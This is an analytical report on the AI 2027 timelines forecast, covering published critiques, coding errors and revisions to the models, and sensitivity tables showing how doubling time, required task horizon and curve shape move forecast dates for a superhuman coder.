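The AI Futures Project published the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025, with the timelines forecast as one of five research supplements. In the scenario, an AI company has a superhuman coder (SC) by March 2027. The forecasters' own medians were later. Lifland's was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028, after allowing for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics and the economy. Kokotajlo's was also 2028. They considered 2027 the most likely single year. The most likely year can come well before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates.

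Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website within weeks, but the timelines model had received little scrutiny. Lifland later estimated that the model took about 5% as much work as the scenario. Hundreds of people had reviewed the scenario, but he thought almost none of them had looked at the timelines write-up. The project offered to pay readers who found mistakes.

The forecast itself already contained some disagreement. In the benchmarks-and-gaps model, FutureSearch's forecasters had a median of 2032, compared with 2028 for Lifland. According to *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, they roughly accepted the estimate of when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, but expected getting from there to an SC to take much longer. This was partly because METR's tasks compare AI with competent people and not with the best engineer at a leading company.

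Peter Johnson, a reader who worked through the simulation code, tried starting horizons from 15 milliseconds to four hours and found that the superexponential runs hardly changed, as in the 15-nanosecond test. He argued that the result depended almost entirely on two inputs, the 10% shortening of each doubling and AI's growing help with research. He thought the forecasters should have published tests showing this. Lifland agreed that they should have given superexponential growth more prominence, and called their version of it crude.

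Another reader tested the second input by switching off AI's help with research in the benchmarks-and-gaps model. Lifland's median moved from about the start of 2029 to March 2031. (A later critic put the difference at four years.)

Lifland revised both models on 7 May and credited Johnson with suggesting or inspiring every change. The table gives the effect of each change on Lifland's median. The effects don't add up exactly to the totals because each comes from its own set of 5,000 random runs.

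| Change | Time-horizon-extension model | Benchmarks-and-gaps model |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger diminishing returns to research | 13 months later | 8 months later |
| Superexponential growth becomes more likely as horizons lengthen | 5 months later | 1 month earlier |
| Uncertainty about the share of progress that comes from software | 3 months later | 2 months later |
| Software's starting share raised from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier | 3 months earlier |
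| New forecast of staff growth | No change | 4 months later |
| New forecast of compute growth | No change | 2 months later |
| Uncertainty about the 10% shortening | 1 month later | 1 month later |
| All changes | 18 months later (February 2029) | 15 months later (March 2030) |

Letting the 10% vary had little effect on the median, even though the input is influential, because values above and below 10% move the date in opposite directions. It can still widen the range of dates around the median. In the base case, a 5% shortening gives March 2028 and a 15% shortening gives March 2027. The April simulation used exactly 10% in every superexponential run, so its published range left out this year of uncertainty. After the revision, Lifland's 80% interval in the time-horizon-extension model ended in 2052 instead of 2039, though the other changes also contributed.

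### The June critique

In June, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a much longer critique. Titotal wrote most of it before the public release of Lifland's revision, and thought the revision answered only some of the objections.

The critique began with the fixed inputs. Every run started from a horizon of exactly 15 minutes, although METR's horizon estimates have wide error bars. The forecasters replied that adding this uncertainty would change little, and they were right, since a twofold error moves the base case by only 4.5 months. After a rough test, Lifland had told Johnson that varying the fixed 10% would also change little, but the May revision let it vary.

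A more damaging test was to run the model backwards, since a formula for how AI progress speeds up should give sensible values for the past as well as the future. With Jurkovic's central values, the model implied that AI progress was 66% faster in early 2025 than in 2022, far more than Jurkovic's guess of a 3 to 30% gain in algorithmic progress would allow. Going back from 2025, the model's progress multiplier soon fell below 1, which makes no sense because it would mean research was slower with AI than without it.

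The model also fitted past horizons poorly. When titotal included the changing pace of research, the superexponential curve was far from METR's earlier measurements. The "exponential" curve was a better match, but still not a close one.

The forecasters withdrew one of their arguments for superexponential growth because it turned out to be evidence against it. They had argued that companies now release models sooner after training than they used to. Suppose a company released two models 24 months apart, the first seven months after finishing it and the second one month after. It finished them 30 months apart, so progress was slower than the release dates suggest.

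titotal also objected to the formula's predictions for very long tasks. At the median settings, the horizon would grow from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks, even without AI's help. An AI company's chips, data and staff barely change in five weeks, so titotal found it hard to see what could cause such a jump. Both lengths are far above either forecaster's central threshold, but the problem starts at shorter horizons. At Lifland's threshold of ten years, the formula already has the horizon doubling every 25 days. That is plausible only if Lifland is right that very long tasks all depend on the same few general skills.

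The benchmarks-and-gaps model had a different weakness. To predict when AI would score 1.5 on RE-Bench, roughly the level of the best human, the forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores. Such a curve needs a ceiling, and they set it at about 2.0 by judgement. They reported that moving the ceiling by 0.25 changed the date by about half a year. But with a ceiling below 1.5, the curve would never reach the target. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, the curve implied that AI had already almost reached that ceiling.

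Lifland and Kokotajlo rejected that fit because it put the maximum score at about 0.5, while METR's reference solutions score 1.0. But the simulation didn't use the fitted curve, which pointed to 2026. It used an 80% range that Lifland had entered, from September 2025 to January 2031. The forecasters said they had included the RE-Bench step largely because of time pressure, and they left it out of their next model.

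### The bug behind the poor fit

The strange results for the past came mostly from the coding error in the progress multiplier. Lifland intended only AI's contribution (the part of the multiplier above 1) to grow by a constant factor with each equal step of progress, but the code applied that factor to the whole multiplier.

In the forecast, the code made AI speed up researchers too much too early. It also underestimated their speed in the past. If we go back half as much AI progress as the forecast covers, the intended rule gives a speed multiplier of 1.01 with Lifland's values. The code gives 0.40, which implies that researchers then worked at 40% of the speed they would have had without AI.

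Fixing this alone delayed the median by nine months. It also brought the model's past multipliers roughly into line with estimates for earlier models that the project collected from six people, including Lifland and Kokotajlo.

With the bug fixed, the superexponential curve fitted past horizons much better, but the exponential curve did worse on the three earliest models. The false slowdown in past research had hidden that a 4.5-month doubling time is too short for those years. The forecasters admitted that the improved superexponential fit owed a lot to luck, since they had not run the test before publication. They would have noticed the bug if they had.

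The forecasters still give such tests limited weight. METR's record is a single noisy trend built from three sets of tasks, and the oldest models' horizons come from tasks a person can finish in seconds. These limitations are a fair reason not to demand a close fit, but they don't justify a multiplier below 1, which the forecasters could have ruled out without any data.

The nine months came on top of the 18 from the May revision and moved the median from February to November 2029. The May revision, which Johnson had prompted, therefore accounted for two-thirds of the total delay. Its largest single change was to the treatment of diminishing returns, although readers argued far more about the superexponential curve.

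### What the forecasters conceded and what they rejected

In his first reply, in June, Lifland wrote on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo that the critique did not overturn their main conclusion that an SC by 2027 was a serious possibility. He said the revised models still put the chance of this at roughly 25 to 40%. He initially wrote that the criticisms would not significantly move their overall median, but later edited the reply to say that they might. The project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

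In a much longer response late in the year, the forecasters acknowledged the bug and admitted that they had explained several points poorly. For instance, they had not made clear that even their "exponential" case speeds up in calendar time once AI helps with research. In December they added a disclaimer to the forecast saying that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

They also apologised for a widely shared graph. Lifland had drawn its curve separately from the timelines model, using a simplified version in which each doubling was supposed to take 15% less time than the last, as a crude way to include AI's help with research. A second coding error gave the curve the wrong shape and made its horizons for 2025 too long. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, had said that new models were in line with this curve.

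The forecasters argued that the mistake had made their case look weaker than it was. The forecasting model's typical path was lower in 2025, so the new AI models would have been above it instead of on it. This argument is correct but limited, since the forecasters conceded that the results were mostly evidence about how fast horizons were doubling, not about whether the doublings were speeding up.

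The forecasters moved further from their critics on superexponential growth. Lifland had originally given it a 45% chance, and by the end of 2025 he thought that number should have been higher. He relied on the conceptual arguments about infinite horizons and the general skills that long tasks need. He agreed with titotal that the recent faster progress was weak evidence for superexponential growth, but thought the data were no stronger as evidence against it.

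The May revision had already changed when the acceleration could begin. It gave a 25% chance that growth was superexponential from the start, and about a 90% chance that it would become so at some horizon. The delayed start seemed arbitrary to titotal, but Lifland answered that the case for easier doublings is much stronger for tasks of years than for tasks of days. A delayed start is consistent with his argument, but it makes the assumption harder to test, because a steady trend at short horizons is no longer evidence against it.

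The forecasters also defended the model's complexity. The full time-horizon-extension model has nine parameters by titotal's count, while METR's trend had only 11 data points. The forecasters replied that leaving out a factor they considered important would force them to adjust for it by intuition afterwards, where nobody could see the adjustment. This is a good argument for writing the assumptions down, but writing them down doesn't make them more accurate. Lifland accepted that he had probably unintentionally tuned some parameters towards his existing beliefs, and that so many free choices were a reason to distrust the forecast.

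### Other curves and other forecasts

To show how little the data constrain the date, titotal drew six curves, each with a plausible reason for which of METR's measurements to trust. None of the curves was titotal's own forecast. The table gives the dates when they reach Jurkovic's threshold of 250 hours and Lifland's of 20,000 hours, both at 80% success.

| Assumption | 250 hours | 20,000 hours |
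|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential case, with Jurkovic's central values | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Steady growth at the 2024–2025 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration, fitted to the whole record | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Steady growth at METR's long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

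Measurements from 2026 have narrowed the choice. The best models had an 80% horizon of about seven hours in November 2026, far short of the two curves that reach 250 hours by mid-2026. METR's long-run rate now looks too slow, since doubling every seven months from 15 minutes in March 2025 would have given less than two hours by November 2026. At METR's latest rate, a doubling every 3.6 months, the best models would reach the two thresholds in about May 2028 and April 2030. Both dates are later than those on titotal's curve for steady growth at the 2024–2025 rate and earlier than those on the curve for gradual acceleration.

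A curve that levels off at 10 hours also looks unlikely. Its growth at seven hours would already have dropped to 30% of the initial rate, and METR has found no such slowdown. But titotal chose 10 hours arbitrarily, and the data can't exclude a ceiling of 100 or 1,000 hours.

Lifland's revised model still gave a more than 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, even with no superexponential growth except from AI's help with research. The same change had a large effect on the AI Futures Model of December 2025. When one reader set its doubling difficulty growth factor to 1, so that doublings never get easier, the date for an automated coder moved to 2042.

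Another forecaster used METR's paper to build a forecast with a median of 2030 and a less than 10% chance for 2027. The forecaster thought it avoided many of titotal's criticisms but was still open to one of them, that it allowed for too little uncertainty about the shape of the curve.

### Should such a sensitive model guide decisions?

Most of all, titotal objected to people basing life decisions on the model. Physicists trust a model that much when it has a strong theory behind it or has been tested successfully against data, and titotal thought this one had neither. Instead, titotal advised people to look for plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and to avoid actions that could badly backfire. The outcome of the dispute gives this advice some support, since anyone who had planned around the April median of August 2027 would have seen it move by more than two years because of corrections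 alone.

Another critic of such forecasts went further and argued that intuitions are only as reliable as the feedback that trained them, and nobody has had feedback on when radically new kinds of AI arrive. On this view, forecasters should give a range of probabilities, because a single median would imply more precision than anyone has. The range should widen as the event becomes less like anything seen before.

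The forecasters answered that people can't avoid making some assumption about the date. A law degree, for instance, costs a lot upfront and pays off over a whole career, so it is worth less if AI will soon transform the work. Someone who enrols without thinking about AI has in effect assumed that this change is far away. Citing "extreme uncertainty" doesn't settle the decision either. A student could ignore AI if the phrase meant an equal chance in each of the next 1,000 years, but not if it meant giving some weight to the short timelines common among AI companies' researchers. The forecasters compared their work to military wargames about Taiwan, which also can't predict a war in detail but leave planners better prepared.

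A reader who accepted most of the technical criticism added that, at least in AI policy, there may be no plan that suits every timeline. Someone who expects highly capable AI within a few years might take a job in state government right away, while someone who expects it in 30 years would do better to build expertise first. A compromise between the two could work badly in both cases.

How much the model's fragility matters depends on the decision. Suppose that a precaution costs C if no SC arrives by the end of 2027 and saves B if one does. It is worth taking when the probability of an SC by then is greater than:

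C / (B + C)

If the precaution would yield a net saving of 20 times its cost, the break-even probability is about 5%. The original model (55%), the corrected one (30%) and the version without superexponential growth (over 10%) all give probabilities above that, so the precaution is worth taking under any of them. If the net saving would be only half the cost, the break-even probability is 67%, and the precaution isn't worth taking under any of them. The versions can lead to different decisions only between these two cases. For example, a net saving of three times the cost gives a break-even probability of 25%, and the decision may depend on whether growth is superexponential.

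The model was therefore good enough to justify modest precautions, but a poor basis for major ones that are hard to reverse. It also played a smaller part in the scenario than many readers assumed. Kokotajlo recalled that the team first chose 2027 because it was his median at the time, based on arguments about training agents and a rough early version of the benchmarks-and-gaps model. Later modelling helped push his median to 2028, but the team kept the original date to avoid rewriting the story. The team used the simulation mainly to check that 2027 was plausible, so its errors weakened that check but did not show that the date was wrong.

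### How the 2025 predictions fared

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's predictions for its first year with what happened. In February they estimated that progress on the measures they could quantify had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, with more data, their preliminary estimate was about 75%. The estimate depends on how they combine the predictions. In February, averages over categories gave 58 to 66%, while individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions to be on pace.

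In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. That period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 at 65% of the predicted pace, or from about August 2027 to late 2028 at 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved the 65% range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in compute and staff.

The individual results varied widely. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than leading companies do in the scenario. Coding uplift was also behind the forecast, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025.

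The task horizon grew almost exactly on schedule, at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model that matches the scenario's dates, though at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken graph. This is some evidence for the model's starting horizon and early doubling time, but very little evidence for or against the assumption critics attacked most, that each doubling takes less time than the last. With the base case's inputs, the 80% horizon in December 2025 would be 60 minutes if doublings stay at 4.5 months and 65 minutes if each takes 10% less time than the last. METR's measurements are far too imprecise to detect a five-minute difference.

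## Which assumption moves the forecast date most?

The doubling time and the shape of the growth curve usually move the date most, and the curve also affects how much the required horizon matters. Raising the required horizon from 1.5 months to ten years delays the base case by more than two years if every doubling takes the same time, but by only eight months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The largest published effect of a single input came when a METR researcher changed one parameter for the curve's shape, which moved the AI Futures Model's date for an automated coder (AC) from 2028 to 2049.

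### Eight versions of the base case

The base case starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025. The table gives the wait for two doubling times, two required horizons and two curves. It leaves out AI's help with research. The doubling times are Lifland and Jurkovic's 4.5 months and METR's long-run seven months. The required horizons are Jurkovic's 1.5 months (250 hours) and Lifland's ten years (20,000 hours).

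| First doubling takes | Required horizon | All doublings take the same time | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 45 months (December 2028) | 29 months (August 2027) |
| 4.5 months | 10 years | 73 months (April 2031) | 37 months (April 2028) |
| 7 months | 1.5 months | 70 months (January 2031) | 45 months (December 2028) |
| 7 months | 10 years | 114 months (September 2034) | 57 months (December 2029) |

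The dates span seven years, although every row starts from the same measurement. December 2028 appears twice, once for fast, steady doublings and once for slow doublings that speed up. Two forecasters can therefore publish the same date while disagreeing about the initial doubling time and whether it shortens.

With steady doublings, the threshold and the doubling time both move the forecast date substantially, and by similar amounts. The higher threshold adds 28 months with the shorter doubling time and 44 with the longer one. The longer doubling time adds 25 months with the lower threshold and 41 with the higher one. With doublings that speed up, the longer doubling time still adds 16 to 20 months, but the higher threshold adds only eight to 12.

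When each doubling takes less time than the last, the threshold loses most of its effect on the forecast date, because raising it adds only the final, shortest doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the doubling from a 250-hour horizon takes 1.6 months, and the doubling from a ten-year horizon takes less than a month.

A short formula separates the inputs:

wait = r × T × N

T is the time the first doubling takes, and N is the total time for all the doublings divided by T. If every doubling takes the same time, N is the number of doublings, which is 10 for the lower threshold and 16.3 for the higher. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, N is 6.5 for the lower threshold and 8.2 for the higher. The share of the wait that remains after AI's help with research is r. It is 1 in the table, about 0.70 with Jurkovic's multiplier for a superhuman coder (SC), and about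 0.65 with Lifland's.

The doubling time and AI's help each change the wait by a fixed proportion. A doubling time of seven months instead of 4.5 lengthens every wait in the table by 56%. Jurkovic's multiplier for AI's help shortens every wait by about 30%, which is 13 months in the base case and 34 months in the slowest one. The 30% figure assumes, as AI 2027 did, that the multiplier depends on what share of the progress is complete.

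The required horizon and the curve are harder to separate because N depends on both, so the effect of each depends on the value chosen for the other. Raising the required horizon from 1.5 months to ten years lengthens the wait by 63% with steady doublings and by 26% with the 10% shortening. Switching from steady doublings to the 10% shortening reduces the wait by 35% for a horizon of 1.5 months and by half for ten years.

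### METR's test of its own date

METR's published range is much narrower than the table's. To test their mid-2029 date for a one-month horizon, Kwa and colleagues made 10,000 random changes to the data for each source of error. These sources included the choice of models and ten combinations of settings for weighting tasks and fitting curves. The resulting 80% interval was about two years wide.

The interval is narrow because these tests all extend the long-run exponential trend. They hold the doubling time constant over the forecast period, and the errors they include make one much longer than eight months unlikely.

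Kwa and colleagues also ran a version that changed the trend by using only models from 2024 and 2025. It put half the probability in late 2026 and 2027, so changing the window moved the date by about the width of the main interval. They had little confidence in this version because it relied on only seven frontier models. It now looks more accurate, though, because METR's latest doubling time implies a date of mid-2027, a year before the main interval begins.

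METR's target is also fairly close, only 6.5 doublings beyond o3's horizon, so a curve in the trend has less time to move the date. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the date comes forward by 11 months, compared with 57 months for the ten-year threshold in the table. A forecaster therefore can't apply METR's two-year interval to a much more distant milestone.

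### Tests of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model lets the shape of the curve vary, and its forecast dates spread much further. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa reported in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* that changing the doubling difficulty growth factor alone could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder (AC) from 2028 to 2049.

Other people who set the factor to 1, for exponential growth, got dates earlier than 2049 because their other inputs differed. One reader got 2042. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo got 2034 with his own values, five years later than his usual forecast.

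The required horizon probably explains part of this disagreement. At the time, Kokotajlo required a horizon of three years for an AC, while Lifland's central value was about 125 years. In the base case, raising the factor from 0.92, Lifland's median, to 1 delays a three-year horizon by 26 months and a 125-year horizon by 44 months. The delays in the full model are longer because it also includes a slowdown in compute growth, which adds the most delay when many doublings remain.

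A test by one of the model's developers, in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, allows a more direct comparison. The developer wanted to know whether a late AC leads to a slower takeoff afterwards, and so tried to reach the same late date by changing different inputs:

| Change to the starting settings | Date of the AC |
|---|---|
| Doubling difficulty growth factor raised to 0.99 | January 2040 |
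| Present doubling time raised to 9.5 months | December 2039 |
| Required horizon raised to its maximum | Earlier than 2040 |
| Required horizon at its maximum, factor raised to 0.95 | July 2038 |
| The same, with a doubling time of 6 months | August 2040 |

Raising the required horizon alone could not delay the AC to 2040, even at the highest setting on the website. As in the base case, a very high required horizon adds only a limited delay as long as doublings keep getting easier.

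Of the two single changes that reach 2040, a factor of 0.99 is more believable than a doubling time of 9.5 months. That doubling time is longer than any estimate from METR's data and more than twice as long as the 2026 estimates. The factor is much harder to rule out, since nobody has measured how much easier doublings become on tasks that take weeks or months. More of the remaining uncertainty about the date therefore comes from the factor than from the doubling time.

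In his notes on the model, Kwa listed the curve as the input that matters most for the AC's date, followed by the current doubling time and the required horizon. He did not think the real date was this uncertain. He suspected that the task horizon was too poorly defined for anyone to determine the factor, and he built a simpler model that does not use horizons.

Tests that change one input and hold the rest fixed can also mislead. Kokotajlo's 2034 date for an AC assumed steady growth and his usual doubling time, then 5.5 months. With a doubling time of about four months, which he thought fitted the recent data, steady growth gave a date of 2030. The shorter doubling time removed four of the five years that assuming steady growth had added.

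Under the base-case formula, cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to four shortens the wait by 27%, or a little over two years if the wait is eight. The saving in the full model is larger, probably because more of the doublings happen before growth in compute slows.

Kokotajlo might also accept a shorter horizon for an AC if growth were exponential, and switching curves would then delay the forecast by less than five years. The dates of 2042 and 2049 might be too late for the same reason, because they combine a steady curve with thresholds that forecasters chose while expecting a faster one.

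### What moved the forecasters' own dates

The forecasters' revisions are a useful check on these tests because somebody found those changes convincing. They also show that a date can depend on parts of a model that none of the tests above varied.

When the AI Futures Project replaced the AI 2027 model in December 2025, it compared the two using Lifland's central values. The old model gave an SC in January 2027 with superexponential growth and in September 2028 with exponential growth, so the curve was worth 20 months. The new model gave December 2031, with a curve that was also superexponential. The project divided the five-year delay roughly as follows:

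| Change between the models | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI with research before the SC | 2 years |
| Slower expected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Compute for experiments becomes a separate input to research | 1 year |
| New estimates, mostly for the horizon trend | 1 year |

About four of the five years therefore came from changes to how the model treats research and its resources, in both the model's structure and its input values. The forecasters said that improvements to the modelling had changed their views more than new evidence about AI had.

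In April 2026 the new evidence mattered more. Kokotajlo and colleagues switched to METR's TH1.1 suite and added Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 to their data. The two main forecasters had both estimated the present doubling time at 5.5 months. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate to 4 months and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the task horizon he requires for an automated coder (AC) from three years to one. His median date for the AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

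The update doesn't break these shifts down by cause, but the formula allows a rough estimate. Counting from April, Kokotajlo's wait fell by about 16 months, from 43 to 27. His doubling time was 27% shorter, which would account for about 12 of those months. Lifland's wait fell by about 19 months, from 70 to 51, and his 18% shorter doubling time would account for about 13 of them.

That leaves about four months of Kokotajlo's revision to be explained by the new models' horizons and his lower threshold together. The lower threshold should contribute little, because each doubling on his curve is 10% shorter than the last. Lowering the threshold from three years to one brings the date forward by less than two months, compared with seven if every doubling took 4.5 months. Lifland's date moved at least as far as Kokotajlo's, although the update lists no change to Lifland's required horizon.

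In November 2026, a different input moved the dates. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulation runs from their existing model in which AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast that month. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in those runs was February 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the forecaster who expected an SAR soonest, had given even odds of one by the end of 2028.

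This effect is much larger than that of AI's help in the base case, partly because reaching an SAR depends on feedback between AI and research that continues after the AC, while the base case stops at a fixed horizon. The filter also changes more than one input. The runs that pass it usually have AI with better research taste, and in the median run AI already matched a median researcher by September 2026.

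The filtered result is also fragile. Few of the runs with Kokotajlo's settings pass the filter, so his share of the result rests on a small number of unusual runs. When the forecasters also required a speedup of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because AI's help grew more slowly in the remaining runs than in most of those that passed the first filter. For their own forecasts, they also relied on several simpler extrapolations.

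### How much the ranking depends on the ranges

Any ranking of the inputs depends on how wide a range the forecaster gives each one. The next table uses Lifland and Jurkovic's 80% intervals from 2025 and a factor of two in each direction for the starting horizon. Each row changes one input in the base case and gives the difference between the earliest and latest dates.

| Input | Range | Difference, steady doublings | Difference, each doubling 10% shorter |
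|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 2.5 to 9 months | 65 months | 42 months |
| Required horizon (Lifland) | 1 month to 1,200 years | 62 months | 13 months |
| Required horizon (Jurkovic) | 16 hours to 2 years | 36 months | 14 months |
| Progress multiplier at the SC (Lifland) | 2.5 to 40 | 14 months | 9 months |
| Starting horizon | 7.5 to 30 minutes | 9 months | 3 months |

For comparison, switching between the two curves moves the date by 16 months at Jurkovic's threshold and 36 months at Lifland's.

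On these ranges, the doubling time moves the forecast date most, but the range used for it is wider than recent data suggest. Narrowing it to run from METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months to its long-run estimate of seven reduces the effect from 65 months to 34 if doublings are steady. Lifland's range for the required horizon then has the largest effect. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the doubling time still has the largest effect, at 22 months.

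A forecaster who expects growth in computing power to slow has good reason to keep the wider range. If compute growth halved, the doubling time in the model by Whitfill and colleagues would rise from 4.5 months to nine, the top of the 2025 interval. METR's confidence intervals don't include this possibility, because they measure uncertainty about the past trend.

The starting horizon can also matter more than the table suggests if a forecaster relies on one model. The interval Cotra gives for Claude Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, or 16 months at 4.5 months per doubling. This is more than the whole effect of Lifland's range for the progress multiplier. Fitting a line through many models avoids most of this error.

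Some parts of the ranking hold for any reasonable ranges of the assumptions. If each doubling is faster than the last, the required horizon loses a larger share of its effect than the doubling time does. This is true whichever thresholds the forecaster compares, because a higher threshold adds only the last doublings, which are the shortest. The shape of the curve always matters more for distant thresholds than for near ones. A twofold error in the starting horizon can't explain disagreements of several years.

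With steady growth, either the doubling time or the required horizon can move the forecast date more, depending on the ranges used for each. The ranking of AI's help is also unsettled. Its effect looks modest in the base case, but it caused the largest change in the December 2025 model and most of the revision in November 2026.

### The same comparison from November 2026

The best models had an 80% horizon of about seven hours in November 2026, so fewer doublings remain than in the original base case. The table repeats the comparison from that point, using METR's latest doubling time instead of 4.5 months. The seven-month rows could represent a return to the long-run rate or, roughly, the latest rate if compute growth halved.

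| First doubling takes | Required horizon | All doublings take the same time | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1.5 months | 18 months | 15 months |
| 3.6 months | 10 years | 41 months | 25 months |
| 7 months | 1.5 months | 36 months | 29 months |
| 7 months | 10 years | 80 months | 49 months |

For a forecaster who accepts Jurkovic's threshold, the forecast date now depends far more on whether the recent pace of doubling continues than on the choice of curve. A return to seven-month doublings would delay the date by 14 to 18 months, while switching curves would move it by three to seven months.

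For a forecaster who requires a ten-year task horizon, the choice of curve still moves the date by 16 months at the latest rate and 31 months at the slower one. The choice of doubling time moves it more, by 24 to 39 months. The choice between the two thresholds moves the date by 23 months if growth is steady at the latest rate and by 10 months if doublings speed up, so the threshold's effect depends on the curve.

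## Do forecasts built on other measures narrow the range?

Forecasts built on other measures narrow the range only a little. They avoid the dispute over the required horizon, but their dates depend on how much AI already speeds up programming and research, which nobody has measured well. In August 2026, three forecasters who used the same methods gave median dates for an automated coder ranging from November 2027 to January 2030. By November 2026, they all thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, mainly because of evidence from one company.

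In August, Lifland and colleagues added two other methods to the AI Futures Model because of disputes over the required horizon and the shape of the horizon's growth curve. The curve's shape alone can move the forecast date by two decades. Kwa had already built a model without horizons because he expected much tighter ranges from rough estimates of more direct measures, such as AI's effect on researchers' speed.

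### Kwa's smaller model

Kwa's model, which METR published in February 2026, forecasts when AI will automate 99% of AI research and development. It has three parts and eight parameters, while the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters.

The first part concerns human labour. If AI automates a share f of research tasks, people can move to the rest, and each remaining task gets 1/(1 − f) times as much human labour. That is twice as much when AI automates half the tasks and 100 times as much when it automates 99%. Kwa assumes that automated tasks never delay research, so its speed depends on the work people still do.

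The second part gives the proportional growth rate of software efficiency, S:

growth rate of S ∝ (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ / S^β

L is the number of human researchers and C is computing power. The exponents α and ζ determine how much each helps, and β determines how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Making software ten times as efficient makes the next proportional gain ten times as hard if β is 1, but only twice as hard if β is 0.3.

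The third part links automation to effective compute, C × S:

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

E is the effective compute at which AI can automate half of all tasks, and v is how quickly automation increases with capability. Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2, so going from 50% to 73% automation takes 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute.

A rough calculation shows how much v matters. Kwa assumes that in January 2026 AI could automate 25 to 50% of the work, and that software efficiency was growing 5-fold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. If that growth stayed constant, getting from 37.5%, the midpoint, to 99% automation would take 5.7 years, until September 2031, with 1/v in the middle of its range. It would take three years at the fast end of the range and 8.4 at the slow end. The starting share matters less, since starting at 25% instead of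 50% adds about 1.2 years.

In the full model, growth in staff and compute slows from 2029, software gets harder to improve, and automation speeds up research. The median date for 99% automation is late 2032 (another passage of the same note gives mid-2032). In Kwa's sensitivity test, the speed of automation and the diminishing returns to software research, β, move this date most. The other parameters have modest effects. The relative importance of labour and compute matters little because both grow quickly. Setting β at 0.9, near the top of its range, gives a date of 2034, and only slow automation combined with a high β puts it after 2036.

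This spread is much smaller than 2028 to 2049, but partly because Kwa's model uses effective compute instead of the horizon, and so has no parameter that makes each doubling easier than the last. Kwa calls his parameter values educated guesses, built the model in about 15 hours, and doesn't put much weight on the exact date. He suggests that a forecaster could estimate v from task horizons, perhaps with a correction for real work, but this would bring back some of the problems of horizon-based forecasts. The model is also hard to test on the past, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

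Kwa's model also fits badly with the 1.7-fold speedup that the AI Futures Project inferred for November 2026 from METR's assessment of Anthropic. Automation in the model speeds up software but not the growth of computing power, so software would have to improve about 2.2 times as fast as it would without AI to match that figure. That would require AI to automate nearly 90% of research, even with the largest value of α in Kwa's range. With middle values for the other inputs, the rough calculation above doesn't reach 90% until about the start of 2029. Either labour matters more than Kwa assumed, automation is about two years ahead of his central path, or the estimate of 1.7 is too high.

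### Extrapolating coding uplift

The forecasters' favourite method in August was to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI help than without it. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the quantity they extrapolate is uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds. The simplest version has three inputs:

wait = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

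Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or just over 21 months. If the count starts in August 2026, an AC arrives in May 2028.

This method is attractive because the date it gives depends little on the uplift required. In the full AI Futures Model, an AC has a median uplift of 32. Kokotajlo chose 20 because that model does not account for the fact that AIs can do coding tasks less efficiently than people do. Using 32 adds 0.7 doublings, or three and a half months. In horizon-based forecasts, moving from Jurkovic's threshold to Lifland's adds more than two years if the doubling time is constant. Uplift also concerns a company's real work, so it avoids the large gap Naam found between horizons on benchmarks and horizons on companies' own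 tasks.

The next table changes one of Kokotajlo's inputs at a time.

| Input changed | Wait from August 2026 | Date of the AC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Required uplift of 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 44 months | April 2030 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |

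The main uncertainty is now the starting value, present uplift. Published figures run from 1.04, the lower result in METR's trial with developers, to 4, the average in Anthropic's staff survey of April 2026, and the forecast date varies by 31 months across that range. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound, but even if the true figure is at least 1.2, the date still varies by 20 months. The starting horizon never mattered this much, because METR can usually measure it to within a factor of about two, while uplift minus 1, the quantity that has to double here, is 75 times as large at the top of the published range as at the bottom.

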